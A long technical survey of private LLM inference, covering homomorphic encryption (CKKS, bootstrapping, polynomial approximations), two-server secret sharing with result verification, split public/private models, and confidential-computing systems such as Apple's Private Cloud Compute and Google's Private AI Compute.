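The embedding table is part of the model. In Llama-2-7B, an open model that researchers use for these tests, it has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, or about 2 per cent of the weights. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi point out in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) that existing systems assume the client looks up the embeddings. A provider who wanted to keep the table secret would need to do the lookup under encryption, which they list as an unsolved problem.

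Some designs simplify the encrypted calculation by having the client do part of it. In *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026), the client decrypts the intermediate values at each non-linear step, applies the function exactly and encrypts the result again. The client must therefore stay online, and it sees many of the model's internal values. This exposure matters little when the weights are published, as they are in that study, but a provider with secret weights would reveal a great deal about its model.

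### Approximate arithmetic on encrypted lists

CKKS works with approximate numbers. To encode 1.234, the client multiplies it by a scale, say 1,000, and gets 1,234. To encrypt this, it picks a large random number a and a small random error e, and calculates

b = message + e − a·s (modulo Q)

where s is the secret key and Q is the modulus. The encrypted number, or ciphertext, is the pair (a, b). With s = 7, Q = 100,000, a = 31,415 and e = 2, b comes to 81,331. To decrypt, the client calculates a·s + b, which is 301,236, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 100,000. That gives 1,236, or 1.236 instead of 1.234.

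CKKS never removes the error and treats it like a rounding error. The error also makes the scheme secure. Without it, anyone who knew a few messages and their ciphertexts could solve for the key, as with the noisy parities in Canetti and Karchmer's work. In the real scheme, a, b and s are polynomials, typically with 65,536 coefficients, and one ciphertext holds up to 32,768 numbers in separate slots.

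The server can add ciphertexts, multiply them slot by slot, and rotate the slots, shifting every number by the same number of places. Multiplying two numbers also multiplies their scales. At a scale of 1,000, 1.234 and 2.5 are stored as 1,234 and 2,500, and their product is 3,085,000. The server divides this by 1,000 to get 3,085, which restores the original scale but also divides the modulus by 1,000. A fresh ciphertext therefore starts with an enormous modulus, which allows a fixed number of multiplications in a row, called levels.

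### Packing a matrix product

A transformer spends much of its effort multiplying lists of numbers by grids of weights, but CKKS has no operation for that. The server has to build it from slot-by-slot multiplication and rotation. Take a grid with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and an encrypted input (5, 6). The correct output is 1·5 + 2·6 = 17 and 3·5 + 4·6 = 39. The server gets there by reading the grid along its diagonals:

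1. It multiplies (5, 6) by the main diagonal, (1, 4), to get (5, 24).
2. It rotates the input to (6, 5) and multiplies by the other diagonal, (2, 3), to get (12, 15).
3. It adds the two results to get (17, 39).

A grid 4,096 numbers wide has 4,096 diagonals and would need nearly as many rotations, which are among the slowest operations in CKKS. A standard rearrangement of the sum reduces the number of rotations to a small multiple of 64, the square root of 4,096.

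Packing, the choice of which number goes in which slot, greatly affects speed. *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the first number of every token's list in one ciphertext, the second number of every list in another, and so on. The server can then apply the weights by scaling whole ciphertexts and adding them up, without rotations. Attention still needs rotations because it multiplies two encrypted matrices together. The system needs 9,648 rotations for all of BERT's matrix products, less than half as many as an earlier system, THOR.

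With this packing, a text of 128 tokens fills only 128 of a ciphertext's 32,768 slots, so MOAI fills the rest with other texts. Zhang and colleagues report 2.36 minutes per text on one graphics processor, averaged over a batch. A full batch of 256 texts would take about ten hours, and no one would get an answer until it finished. Lim and colleagues note that the texts must also come from one customer or from customers who share a key, and a clinic could hardly share a key with strangers.

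### Polynomials in place of softmax

Softmax needs exponentials and a division, and CKKS offers neither. The server replaces them with formulas that use only addition and multiplication. For the exponential, one option that Lim and colleagues describe is

eˣ ≈ (1 + x/128)¹²⁸

which takes seven squarings. For x = −1 it gives 0.366, and the true value is 0.368. For division, the server can use Newton's method, which improves a guess g at 1/a by replacing it with g·(2 − a·g). To find 1/4 from a first guess of 0.2, it gets 0.24, then 0.2496, then 0.2499994. The seven squarings use up seven levels, and each round of Newton's method uses two more.

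Formulas like these work only within a limited range. With a first guess of 0.2, Newton's method succeeds for any a between 0 and 10. For a = 11, the result should approach 0.09, but after six rounds it is below −10,000. An ordinary program would check the range first, but the server can't see the encrypted number. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) explains that a single value outside its expected range can cause a chain of such failures and make the whole output unrecoverable.

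Language models make this worse because they occasionally produce huge values. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the inputs to one rescaling step in Llama reached 2,244. A polynomial that is accurate over such a wide range needs many more multiplications. The team used two remedies that other researchers had developed for ordinary language models. They put a few fixed tokens in front of every prompt to absorb the most extreme values. They also applied a geometric rotation to the model's internal lists of numbers, which spreads a large value over many positions. For example, the list (0, 0, 0, 10) can become (5, 5, 5, 5), which has the same geometric length but half the maximum. The weights can include the reverse rotation, so the model's answers stay the same. Together, the two remedies reduced the range from about 2,400 to 6 without retraining.

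The approximations don't have to be very precise. Park and colleagues simulated the encrypted calculation and found that an error of about one part in 4,000 at each step did not make Llama measurably worse at predicting text.

### Bootstrapping

A transformer with dozens of layers needs far more multiplications in a row than a ciphertext allows. Bootstrapping refreshes the ciphertext so that the server can continue computing.

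Suppose the example ciphertext, (31,415, 81,331), has reached its last level, where the modulus is 100,000. The server can treat it as a ciphertext with a much larger modulus, such as 100 trillion. But decrypting it would then give 301,236, because the remainder step no longer removes the extra 300,000. The server has to remove an unknown multiple of 100,000 from a number it can't read.

A sine wave that repeats every 100,000 does this, because it has the same height at 301,236 as at 1,236. A sine wave is almost a straight line near zero, so with the right scaling its height at 1,236 is about 1,235, which is close enough. The server calculates the sine with another polynomial, which uses up many of the levels the larger modulus has just provided. This is one reason bootstrapping takes so much computation.

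Gazelle got the same benefit by having its client decrypt and re-encrypt the numbers after every linear layer. Bootstrapping moves that work to the server. One bootstrap takes about 19 milliseconds on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor, according to *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026). A model needs many bootstraps, often one after another, so the delays add up. Dividing a single bootstrap among eight H100s reduced the time only to 11.5 milliseconds, because the processors have to keep exchanging data.

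### After each token

Unlike BERT, a model that generates text has to run again for every new token. As it processes the prompt, it stores two lists of numbers per token in each layer, called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. Here the server stores them encrypted and adds another pair in each layer for each new token, so it doesn't have to process the whole text again.

In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) designed a way to pack this growing store into ciphertexts. They report that Llama-3-8B takes less than 100 seconds per token on a graphics processor, but a 200-token summary could still take over five hours. One difficulty is that a single token leaves most of a ciphertext's slots empty. The division in softmax, for example, works on one number, but the server has to process all 32,768 slots.

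Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) report in *ROSETTA* that non-linear steps take over 70 per cent of Cachemir's time per token. Their system runs some of these steps in another scheme, TFHE, which encrypts one number at a time and finds the result in an encrypted lookup table. A softmax over 1,024 numbers took 44.1 seconds in CKKS alone, 57.9 seconds in TFHE alone, and 22.2 seconds with the exponentials in CKKS and the division in TFHE. Overall, ROSETTA generates text 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast as Cachemir.

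In the simplest method for choosing each token, the server returns the encrypted logits, and the clinic decrypts them, picks a token and sends back its encrypted embedding. This requires the clinic to be online once per token, which is much less often than once per layer. But the clinic also receives the complete set of logits every time, which is what Carlini and colleagues needed to recover a model's last layer.

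The server can instead choose the token under encryption, and Lim and colleagues cite several methods for doing so. The clinic could then stay offline while the server generates the summary. But the server couldn't read the token that marks the end of the text, so it would have to generate a fixed number of tokens every time. Lim and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet combined the encrypted store, the choice of tokens and the embedding lookup in one system, so fully private text generation remains an open problem.

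### Twenty systems, mostly with modified models

Only 20 per cent of the implementations in Al Badawi and colleagues' survey (four, if each system is counted once) keep the whole prompt encrypted and run a standard model without retraining or replacing any part of it. Among the others, Powerformer replaces softmax and layer normalisation in BERT with simpler functions and then retrains the model. These changes made it faster than THOR, but a provider would have to retrain and retest every model it sells this way.

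Al Badawi and colleagues also found that polynomial approximations of the original functions kept accuracy high on models from BERT-Tiny to Llama-3-8B, so the reason to change the model is speed rather than accuracy.

Park and colleagues don't change the model and encrypt only part of the prompt. Their system accepts 4,096 tokens, of which the last 128 are encrypted. A clinic could send its instructions and some general medical guidelines unencrypted and encrypt a short passage about the patient. This works only if the sensitive part is short and comes last, but patients' notes are often long and sensitive throughout.

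According to the survey, encrypted inference takes roughly 10,000 times as long as ordinary inference. A step that normally takes 20 milliseconds would take about 200 seconds. Al Badawi and colleagues conclude that encrypted inference now works for large models but remains impractical for many uses where a person is waiting for the answer.

Their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, is also small by current standards. Many of the largest models save time by using only a fraction of their weights for each token, and which weights they use depends on the token. A server that can't read the token can't select those weights, so it would presumably have to use all of them.

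### The fastest results

All the times in the table are for reading 128 encrypted tokens. None includes writing a reply.

| System | Model | Graphics processors | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricycle (2025) | BERT | One | 100.5 seconds |
| TurboFHE (2026) | BERT | One H100 | 15.0 seconds |
| TurboFHE (2026) | BERT | Eight H100s | 4.9 seconds |
| Cerium (2025) | Llama-3-8B | Eight B200s | 134 seconds |
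| TurboFHE (2026) | Llama-3-8B | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 seconds |

The Tricycle figure comes from *Tricycle* (Lim, Kalagi and colleagues, 2025), and *A Scalable Multi-GPU Framework for Encrypted Large-Model Inference* (2025) describes Cerium. TurboFHE is a program that determines how to divide an encrypted calculation among the available processors. It contributes no new cryptography, and much of its speed comes from careful engineering. THOR's designers took 602 seconds to run BERT on an A100, an older processor. TurboFHE ran the same encrypted algorithm on the same type of processor in 24.6 seconds.

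Adding processors helps less. Going from one RTX PRO 6000 to eight cut Llama-3-8B's time from 85.3 seconds to 21.6, which is about four times as fast but uses about twice as much total processor time. The single-processor time also gives a rough check on the survey's factor of 10,000. Llama-3-8B's weights fill about 16 gigabytes, and one processor needs about 10 milliseconds just to read them from memory. An ordinary run takes at least that long, so the encrypted run took at most about 8,500 times as long.

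Park and colleagues' paper reports that Llama-2-7B, running on eight RTX 4090 consumer graphics cards, takes 85 seconds to read the prompt and then 33 seconds to generate each token. A 200-token summary would take just under two hours. These figures are estimates, because the team timed one of the model's 32 layers and scaled up the result, and they leave out the step that chooses each token. The slides for Park, Park and colleagues' talk on *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* report 15 seconds to the first token and one second for each token after that, on eight newer RTX 5090s. At that speed, the same summary would take three and a half minutes, compared with 46 hours for BumbleBee. Newer cards alone are unlikely to explain a thirtyfold improvement, and the slides don't break down the timings, so they need confirmation.

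### Specialised chips

Several companies are designing chips for encrypted calculation. In September 2025 one of them, Cornami, announced an encrypted language model with the start-up DESILO and promised "real-world speed and accuracy" (Cornami, 2025). Craig Gentry, who devised the first fully homomorphic encryption scheme and now works for Cornami, said that multiplying encrypted data by unencrypted weights affects more than 90 per cent of a language model's computation. CybersecAsia's *DESILO and Cornami launch encrypted AI model that balances privacy and performance* reports that he expects the company's hardware to do this multiplication orders of magnitude faster than traditional encrypted approaches.

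If the hardware speeds up only those products, text generation could be only slightly faster. In Cachemir, non-linear steps take over 70 per cent of the time per token, so even if everything else took no time, the system would be less than one and a half times as fast. A useful chip has to speed up bootstrapping and the polynomials too. A chip that did all of this work 100 times faster than a graphics processor would cut the 200-second step to two seconds.

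Specialised chips also have to outperform ordinary ones. The Cerium paper reports that its software already brings graphics processors close to the performance of chips designed for this kind of encryption, and TurboFHE has since improved on Cerium. Anyone can rent a graphics processor today, while most of the evidence for Cornami's hardware comes from the company itself.

### What the returned ciphertext can reveal

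CKKS hides the clinic's notes from the server. It doesn't by itself hide the weights from the clinic, even though the clinic never receives them.

Suppose the server applies the second row of the earlier grid, with weights 3 and 4, to the encrypted inputs 5 and 6. The clinic decrypts the answer, 39, and learns that 5 times the first weight plus 6 times the second is 39, which isn't enough to find either weight. But each ciphertext is a pair, (a, b), and the server applies the weights to both halves. If the clinic chose the random numbers 10 and 21 as the first halves for its two inputs, the first half of the returned ciphertext is 3·10 + 4·21 = 114. Because the clinic knows the 10 and the 21, this gives it a second equation, and it can solve for both weights.

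An encryption scheme has circuit privacy if the encrypted result reveals nothing about the server's calculation beyond the answer. Juvekar and colleagues required this property for Gazelle and called it function privacy. Servers usually achieve it through noise flooding, which adds enough random noise to the result to hide traces of the calculation while keeping the answer readable.

Noise flooding makes private inference slower. *XONN* (2019) points out that Gazelle's published timings include neither of the two methods its designers proposed for circuit privacy. Noise flooding would have made the encrypted part of Gazelle 3 to 3.6 times slower. On one digit-reading network, where encryption took 55 per cent of the online time, the online phase would have taken more than twice as long. A fully encrypted system returns only its final result, so it would need to flood once instead of at every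 layer. But noise in CKKS affects the last digits of the answer, so the server would have to carry extra digits to leave room for it.

None of six systems from 2026 explicitly includes circuit privacy in its security model. Themis, the Llama system in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, treats the weights as public. TurboFHE and the system by Park and colleagues are designed to keep the prompt private but offer no guarantees about the weights.

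The other three do promise to keep the weights from the client. The Cachemir paper says that the system's security reduces to that of CKKS. *Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference with Optimized Homomorphic Encryption and Secure Collaborative Computing* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) likewise relies on semantic security, which means that a ciphertext reveals nothing to someone without the key. But the client has the key, so this argument can't protect the weights from the client. The system in that paper classifies a text within 3 seconds on a desktop processor, but only because the client helps with the non-linear steps, which gives it more to examine than a final result. ROSETTA's security model includes the same promise and assumes that both sides follow the protocol. That assumption doesn't protect the weights either, because a client can follow the protocol and still study the ciphertext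 it gets back.

The danger may be small in practice. Dozens of layers, with bootstrapping in between, scramble the traces far more than a single multiplication does, and recovering billions of weights from them could well be infeasible. But the security proofs don't cover this, so a provider that relies on it is assuming the problem is hard. One alternative is to protect the secret weights separately. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) does this for an open model that a company has fine-tuned, dividing it into public and private parts so that only the company's additions need protection from the client.

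## What changes when the weights are public

Most of the protocols described so far hide the query from the server and the weights from the client. If the weights are public, only the query needs protection, so comparing the two cases helps show how much of the overhead comes from hiding the model.

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a protocol for a client whose device is too small to run the open-weight model it wants to use. Two servers run the model instead. Neither can read the query unless they collude, and the client can check their results.

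### Dividing the query between two servers

According to Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, who built a competing system, the servers' job in this protocol is to multiply the client's lists of numbers by the model's grids of weights. A simple protocol of this kind repeats four steps for each grid:

1. The client splits its list into two random-looking shares and sends one to each server.
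2. Each server multiplies its share by the weights.
3. Both servers return their results.
4. The client adds the results, applies the next non-linear function itself and moves on to the next grid.

The one-weight layer from the Delphi example, with w = 3 and b = 2, shows why this needs no encryption. Working modulo 101, the client splits its input of 5 into 40 and 66. The first server calculates 3·40 + 2 = 122, which is 21 modulo 101, and the second calculates 3·66 = 198, which is 97. The client adds 21 and 97 to get 118, which is 17 modulo 101, the correct answer. Pentyala, Golob and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction*, point out that any linear layer with public weights works this way, without messages between the servers. If the 3 were secret from both servers, they would need a Beaver triple and an exchange of messages to multiply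 by it.

The non-linear steps become easier too. Delphi uses a garbled circuit for ReLU because a client that saw a layer's output could work out the weights. When the weights are public, the client can be allowed to see every intermediate value, so it can calculate ReLU or softmax in plaintext. In Maverick, a system by Merbaum and colleagues, the client computes these functions and attention.

Gupta, Katz and Miers report that their protocol is about 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, the system that held the record for the largest privately run model. The two servers do only ordinary inference, although a client would presumably have to pay both. To use Llama 2-70B, the client needs 179 megabytes of storage, which would fit on a phone, instead of 140 gigabytes for the weights.

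The network can still be slow. In Maverick's private mode, each multiplication requires a message to the server and back, and Merbaum and colleagues consider this practical only over very fast connections. If a simple protocol needed four exchanges for each of Llama 2-70B's 80 layers, and each exchange took 10 milliseconds, the client would wait 3.2 seconds per token, or nearly 11 minutes for a 200-token summary.

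### Checking the servers' arithmetic

Gupta, Katz and Miers allow for malicious servers, which may return wrong numbers. The client checks the results using information that the model's owner publishes alongside the weights.

Freivalds' algorithm, a standard check for matrix products, can do this with less work than repeating the calculation. Take the grid with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the input (5, 6) and the correct output (17, 39). Multiplying the first row by 2 and the second by 7, both chosen at random, and adding the results gives a single row, (23, 32). The client multiplies this row by the input and gets 23·5 + 32·6 = 307. Applying the same multipliers to the server's output gives 2·17 + 7·39 = 307, so the answer passes. If the server had returned (17, 40), the second sum would have been 314, and the answer would have failed.

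Combining the rows takes as much work as the original multiplication, but it doesn't depend on the query, so someone can do it once in advance. The multipliers must then stay secret from the server, because a server that knew them could return (24, 37), a wrong answer that also gives 307. Merbaum and colleagues report that Gupta, Katz and Miers' check relies on a trusted party to set it up, and that this party must not collude with the server.

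Maverick avoids the trusted party. Its preparation uses an error-correcting code, which spreads any mistake in the output over many positions. After the server answers, the client picks a few positions at random and checks them. The preparation contains no secrets, so anyone can verify it. But the client has to store much more data than in Gupta, Katz and Miers' protocol, and Merbaum and colleagues call this storage a key bottleneck.

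Checking a model's output is fast when the weights are public. With Maverick's private mode off, which let the server read the prompts, a laptop without a separate graphics card received 7 to 15 checked tokens per second from Llama 4, a model with 400 billion parameters. FlashProve, Anthropic's system for zero-knowledge proofs, can keep weights secret, but it needs 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove one token from the same model after a 1,024-token prompt. Maverick is hundreds of times faster by these figures, although the tasks differ because its speed is for a run of tokens after the prompt.

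### If the servers collude

The operators of the two servers in the example hold the shares 40 and 66. If they exchange shares, they can add them to recover the client's value, 5, without the client ever finding out. Gupta, Katz and Miers' method protects against a server that sends false data, but not against two operators who combine their shares.

The client therefore has to choose operators with good reasons not to cooperate with each other. For their two-server system, Pentyala and colleagues suggest two independent cloud companies, or the model's owner and an independent organisation. A clinic would find it hard to judge how independent they are. Two hosting companies may rent machines in the same data centre, one may buy the other, and a court could order both to hand over what they have. Still, a dishonest employee or an intruder at one company would learn nothing, which is a clear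 improvement on ordinary hosting.

Maverick needs only one server. It hides the client's numbers with masks whose security depends on a version of the Learning Parity with Noise problem. In the private-inference tests, though, the client was a data-centre graphics processor with a direct link to the server's graphics processor. It spent 19 to 27 milliseconds on each token from a 72-billion-parameter model, not counting the time to prepare the masks.

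Less rigorous ways of hiding the query work poorly when the weights are public. *Hidden No More* describes an attack that recovers prompts almost perfectly from the intermediate values of open-weight models, even when the client has shuffled the values or added noise. A host that offers such protection for an open model may be able to read much more than its customers expect.

### The comparison with SIGMA

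Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues report in *Sigma* that their system, SIGMA, which hides the model, took 27 seconds and 12.35 gigabytes of communication to process 128 tokens with Llama2-7B on a fast local network, and about six minutes over a slower long-distance connection. Without protection the model took 0.37 seconds, so SIGMA was 73 times slower on the local network. Speeding SIGMA up 11 to 14 times would cut the 27 seconds to between 1.9 and 2.5, though hiding the model does not necessarily account for a slowdown of that size.

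But the two systems differ in much more than whether the weights are secret:

| | SIGMA | Gupta, Katz and Miers |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | The client and the provider | Two servers |
| Weights | Secret from the client | Public |
| Behaviour it tolerates | Both parties follow the protocol | Servers may cheat but not collude |
| Can the client check the answer? | No | Yes |
| Other trusted party | A dealer who prepares keys | A party who sets up the check |

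The newer protocol's lead is more impressive because it guards against cheating servers and SIGMA doesn't. But its client has to trust two outside companies not to collude, and some of the speed may come from that assumption.

The dealer's preparation, which SIGMA's timings leave out, can take longer than the inference. In Pentyala and colleagues' system, which also uses a dealer, preparing 512 predictions takes 78 seconds, and the servers then complete them in about five seconds.

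Pentyala and colleagues offer a closer comparison because they calculated the communication for one model under different secrecy settings. Their system won a 2026 competition to predict how strongly a secret candidate drug binds to a known protein. With public weights, as in the competition, each server sends about 0.5 megabytes per prediction. This rises to 41.5 megabytes when the drug, the protein and the weights are all secret.

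Much of the increase comes from hiding the protein, which raises the number of secure comparisons, used for steps like ReLU, from about 12,600 to 435,000. At the same traffic per comparison, the 435,000 comparisons would take about 17 megabytes. The other 24 megabytes or so would then come from the linear layers, which need no communication if the weights are public. By this rough estimate, hiding the weights multiplies the traffic by about 2.4.

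That is well below 11, but Pentyala and colleagues' servers still do the non-linear steps under protection. Having the client do them itself, as in Maverick, removes the most demanding part of private inference. Publishing the weights may therefore save more by letting the client see the intermediate values than by letting the servers see the weights.

### A public model with a private addition

Many companies adapt an open-weight model with their own data instead of training one from scratch, so only the adaptation is secret. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* describes a system for this case. The client runs the public model on its own computer, and the server keeps the adaptation.

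The system uses a common method of adaptation called LoRA, which leaves the original weights W alone and adds a correction:

output = Wx + ABx

A and B are long, thin grids. If W is 4,096 numbers wide and high, it holds 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, the setting in the main speed test, A and B together hold 65,536 weights, or 0.4 per cent as many as W.

The client calculates Wx itself. It also encrypts x with CKKS and sends it to the server, which multiplies it by the secret matrices A and B and returns the encrypted correction. The client decrypts this, adds it to Wx and continues. The client's text stays hidden from the server, which never sends A or B to the client. The client does receive each correction, though, and has to stay online throughout.

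The designers tested the system with ChatGLM2-6B, an open model with 6.2 billion parameters, by having it sort messages by sensitivity. It classified about 97 per cent of 283 test messages correctly. Its best speed was 1.61 seconds per token, reached only with inputs of about 1,000 tokens, so a text of that length takes about 27 minutes. The system reaches this speed by processing many tokens together, which it could not do when writing a reply one token at a time.

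The designers compare their 1.61 seconds with 200 seconds per token for PUMA, an earlier system that ran a 7-billion-parameter model. The comparison is uneven because PUMA protects the whole model, while this system protects only a tiny part of one. The client also needs a computer that can run the public model, whose weights take up about 12 gigabytes at two bytes each.

### Can the client recover the addition?

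The correction is a linear function of x, and a client that sees enough inputs and outputs of a linear layer can solve for its weights, as Amazon's customers could in 2016. To prevent this, the server adds a secret offset to the input and small random errors to the output, and the client learns only the remainder when the result is divided by a fixed number, q.

The designers prove that anyone who could recover the weights from such remainders could also solve a version of Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard and on which CKKS also relies. The proof requires the offset to be large compared with q. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, the offset's length must be at least 128 times q. The model must also work well after retraining with these remainders, and the designers are not sure that suitable values exist for every task. With smaller offsets, the proof depends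 on a variant of the problem whose hardness "still needs further studies".

The theorem also assumes an idealised layer, in which the secret weights are independent random numbers and the client's inputs are random. A trained LoRA correction is the product of two thin grids, so its weights are closely related to one another, and a real client can choose its inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that the layer a company would deploy resists extraction. The designers only argue that it does, and they didn't test it against any extraction attack.

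*Gecko* takes a similar approach to images and sounds, with more testing but fewer proofs. A clinic with a chest X-ray would run a public image network on its own computer, encrypt the resulting features and send them to the server, where a small private model turns them into a diagnosis. This takes 0.4 to 2.2 seconds and at most 10.8 megabytes, compared with about a minute to run the image network ResNet-50 entirely under encryption.

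Dividing the model can make it easier to copy. The last layer of an image network has already discarded most of the picture, so a copier who starts from its output has a simpler relationship to learn than one who starts from the pixels. Gecko reduces this risk by sending features from several layers, compressed with fixed random projections. In Gecko's tests, copiers who reused the public network did no better overall than copiers who trained their own models in the usual way. But the tests assume that clients calculate the features honestly, and the guarantee doesn't cover a client that sends invented ones. Muse had already shown how much a dishonest client can gain in other protocols.

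Neither system prevents imitation, and a client of the LoRA system already has the public model to start from.

### Which businesses could use these designs

The two-server design suits companies that sell computing time on open-weight models, since they have no weights to hide. Customers have good reason to rent, because the hardware to run Kimi K3, a leading open model, costs $550,000 to $1 million, according to an estimate cited by Merbaum and colleagues. But each host needs a partner that customers will believe is independent of it, which is commercially awkward.

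Splitting the model suits a firm whose main asset is a modest adaptation, such as a legal or medical assistant, trained on private records. Its customers need fairly powerful computers to run a language model, but much less powerful ones for Gecko's image networks. For a firm whose only secret is its prompt, Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues suggest using secure inference to combine the prompt with a customer's private data on a public model, without either side seeing the other's text.

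None of this helps OpenAI or Anthropic protect their strongest models. The two-server design would require them to publish the weights. Splitting a model would require them to publish the base model, which accounts for most of the training cost, and keep only the adaptation secret. Their remaining options are systems like SIGMA or fully encrypted inference.

MOSAIC, a system that Merbaum and colleagues compare with Maverick, hides both the query and the weights from the graphics processors that do most of the computation. It can do this because another processor, which both sides have to trust, handles the secrets.

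## Confidential hardware as the alternative to cryptography

Confidential hardware lets a server decrypt a client's query and run the model on it at nearly full speed, inside a processor that prevents the machine's owner from reading the data being processed. The client's privacy depends on the processor's design and the companies that made it, rather than on mathematics as in Delphi. In return, the client can use models with hundreds of billions of parameters and get an answer in seconds.

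### Encrypted memory, attestation and keys

A confidential processor encrypts data on its way to memory and decrypts it on its way back, with a key that never leaves the processor. The protected program usually runs in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer that the real machine's operators can start and stop but not read. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

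Language models run mostly on graphics processors, so the protection has to extend to those processors. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's chips do this by encrypting traffic between the main processor and the graphics processors, and between one graphics processor and another.

The clinic also needs to know which program will read its patient's notes, which encrypted memory doesn't show. It can find out through attestation, a signed statement from the processor. When the virtual machine starts, the processor calculates a hash of the virtual machine's software, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes. The processor signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The clinic's computer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program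 the clinic trusts. The statement also contains a public key that the virtual machine has just created, so the clinic can encrypt the notes for that virtual machine alone.

A provider can use attestation to protect its weights too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a way to do it (Pattern Labs has since renamed itself Irregular):

1. The provider stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key in a separate key service.
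2. The virtual machine copies the encrypted weights and sends its attestation to the key service.
3. The key service checks that the hash belongs to an approved program.
4. If it does, the service encrypts the decryption key for that virtual machine and sends it over.

Someone who steals the disk gets only encrypted weights, but anyone who can edit the list of approved programs can add one that decrypts them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an intruder who takes over the provider's administrator account at a cloud company, changes the key service's policy and decrypts the weights. The provider can prevent this by running the key service inside confidential hardware as well, though such a system is difficult to build. For the riskiest models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

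A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. A program that copies every prompt to a hidden file could still pass attestation. All the parties therefore need access to the source code and a way to confirm that the running program came from it. One method is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source and checks that the resulting files are identical.

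### Two secrets and three parties

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish the client, the model owner and the cloud company that runs the machines. The client's data and the weights need separate protection. If the cloud company decrypts the clinic's notes on arrival and then passes them to the virtual machine, it can read the notes even if it can't read the weights.

Protecting both would let a provider rent machines, or install its model in a customer's building, without handing over usable weights. For models that need RAND's security level 4 (SL4) or above, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also consider hiding the weights from the provider's own staff from the start of training. In a footnote, they rule out homomorphic encryption as not yet mature enough for inference at this scale.

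Their paper presents a design and lists risks, but doesn't announce a service. The essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* predicts, with about 70 per cent confidence, that OpenAI and Anthropic will each launch one by mid-2027.

### What Apple promises

Apple has gone furthest in putting these ideas into practice. Its Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for the model on a customer's iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets five requirements for the system:

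- **Stateless computation:** a server uses a request only to answer it, then deletes it.
- **Enforceable guarantees:** the technology itself has to enforce the privacy rules, without relying on staff to follow them.
- **No privileged access:** Apple's engineers cannot get at user data, even to fix an outage.
- **Non-targetability:** an attacker cannot go after one person's data without trying to break into the whole system.
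- **Verifiable transparency:** outside researchers can check the other four.

Apple left remote login and general-purpose logging out of the servers' software, so engineers have no ordinary way to view a request or accidentally record it. The servers also change their storage encryption keys at every restart, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

Apple's system makes users hard to target. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the user. The system then offers the phone a small group of servers, and the phone encrypts its request for those servers only. If an attacker controlled one server out of 1,000 and each phone got a group of ten, the attacker could decrypt about one request in a hundred but couldn't choose whose.

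Apple also plans for attackers who gain physical access to the machines. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the case and activating a tamper switch. Staff inspect the server again when it reaches the data centre, and an observer from outside Apple monitors the process.

### How outsiders can check

Apple lists the hash of every version of the servers' software in a public log, and nobody can remove an entry without being detected. A phone sends data only to servers whose attestation matches the log. Apple therefore can't run a special version for one user without first listing it publicly.

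Researchers can download the software and run a simulated server on a Mac. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reports rewards of up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. Apple has also published a standard assurance report on its controls over the system that prepares the servers, covering May 2025 to April 2026 (Apple, 2026).

These checks have gaps. Apple allows itself up to 90 days after listing a version to publish the software, so a phone may use a version for weeks before anyone outside Apple can examine it. Apple publishes only part of the source code, and compiled software takes a long time to analyse. Apple also designs the phone, the server's chip and the software that does the checking, so users still have to trust it as a manufacturer, even though they no longer have to trust every Apple engineer with access to a data centre.

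All five requirements protect users rather than the model's weights. That made sense when Apple ran its own models on its own machines, but since June 2026 it has also been using Google's machines. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the newest Apple models build on technology from Google's Gemini, and that the most demanding tasks run in Google's data centres on NVIDIA graphics processors, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. This hardware could also hide Apple's weights from Google, but in the announcement Apple promises this protection only for user data.

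Phones still accept only software that Apple has approved. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), the two companies also built open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect it. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over a summer preview, so early users had less protection than the finished design is meant to provide.

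### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched a similar system in November 2025. Its uses on Pixel phones include suggestions from a feature called Magic Cue and summaries of recordings, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that a phone connects to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor, which passes the request to Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Google says its hardened TPU platform gives protection "comparable to" that of ordinary confidential hardware.

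Outsiders could check less of Google's system at launch than of Apple's. The phone verifies the first server, but Google's internal systems verify the rest against Google's own reference values. Google publishes hashes of the software in a ledger, so researchers can tell that a program has changed but not what it does. Google said it planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases.

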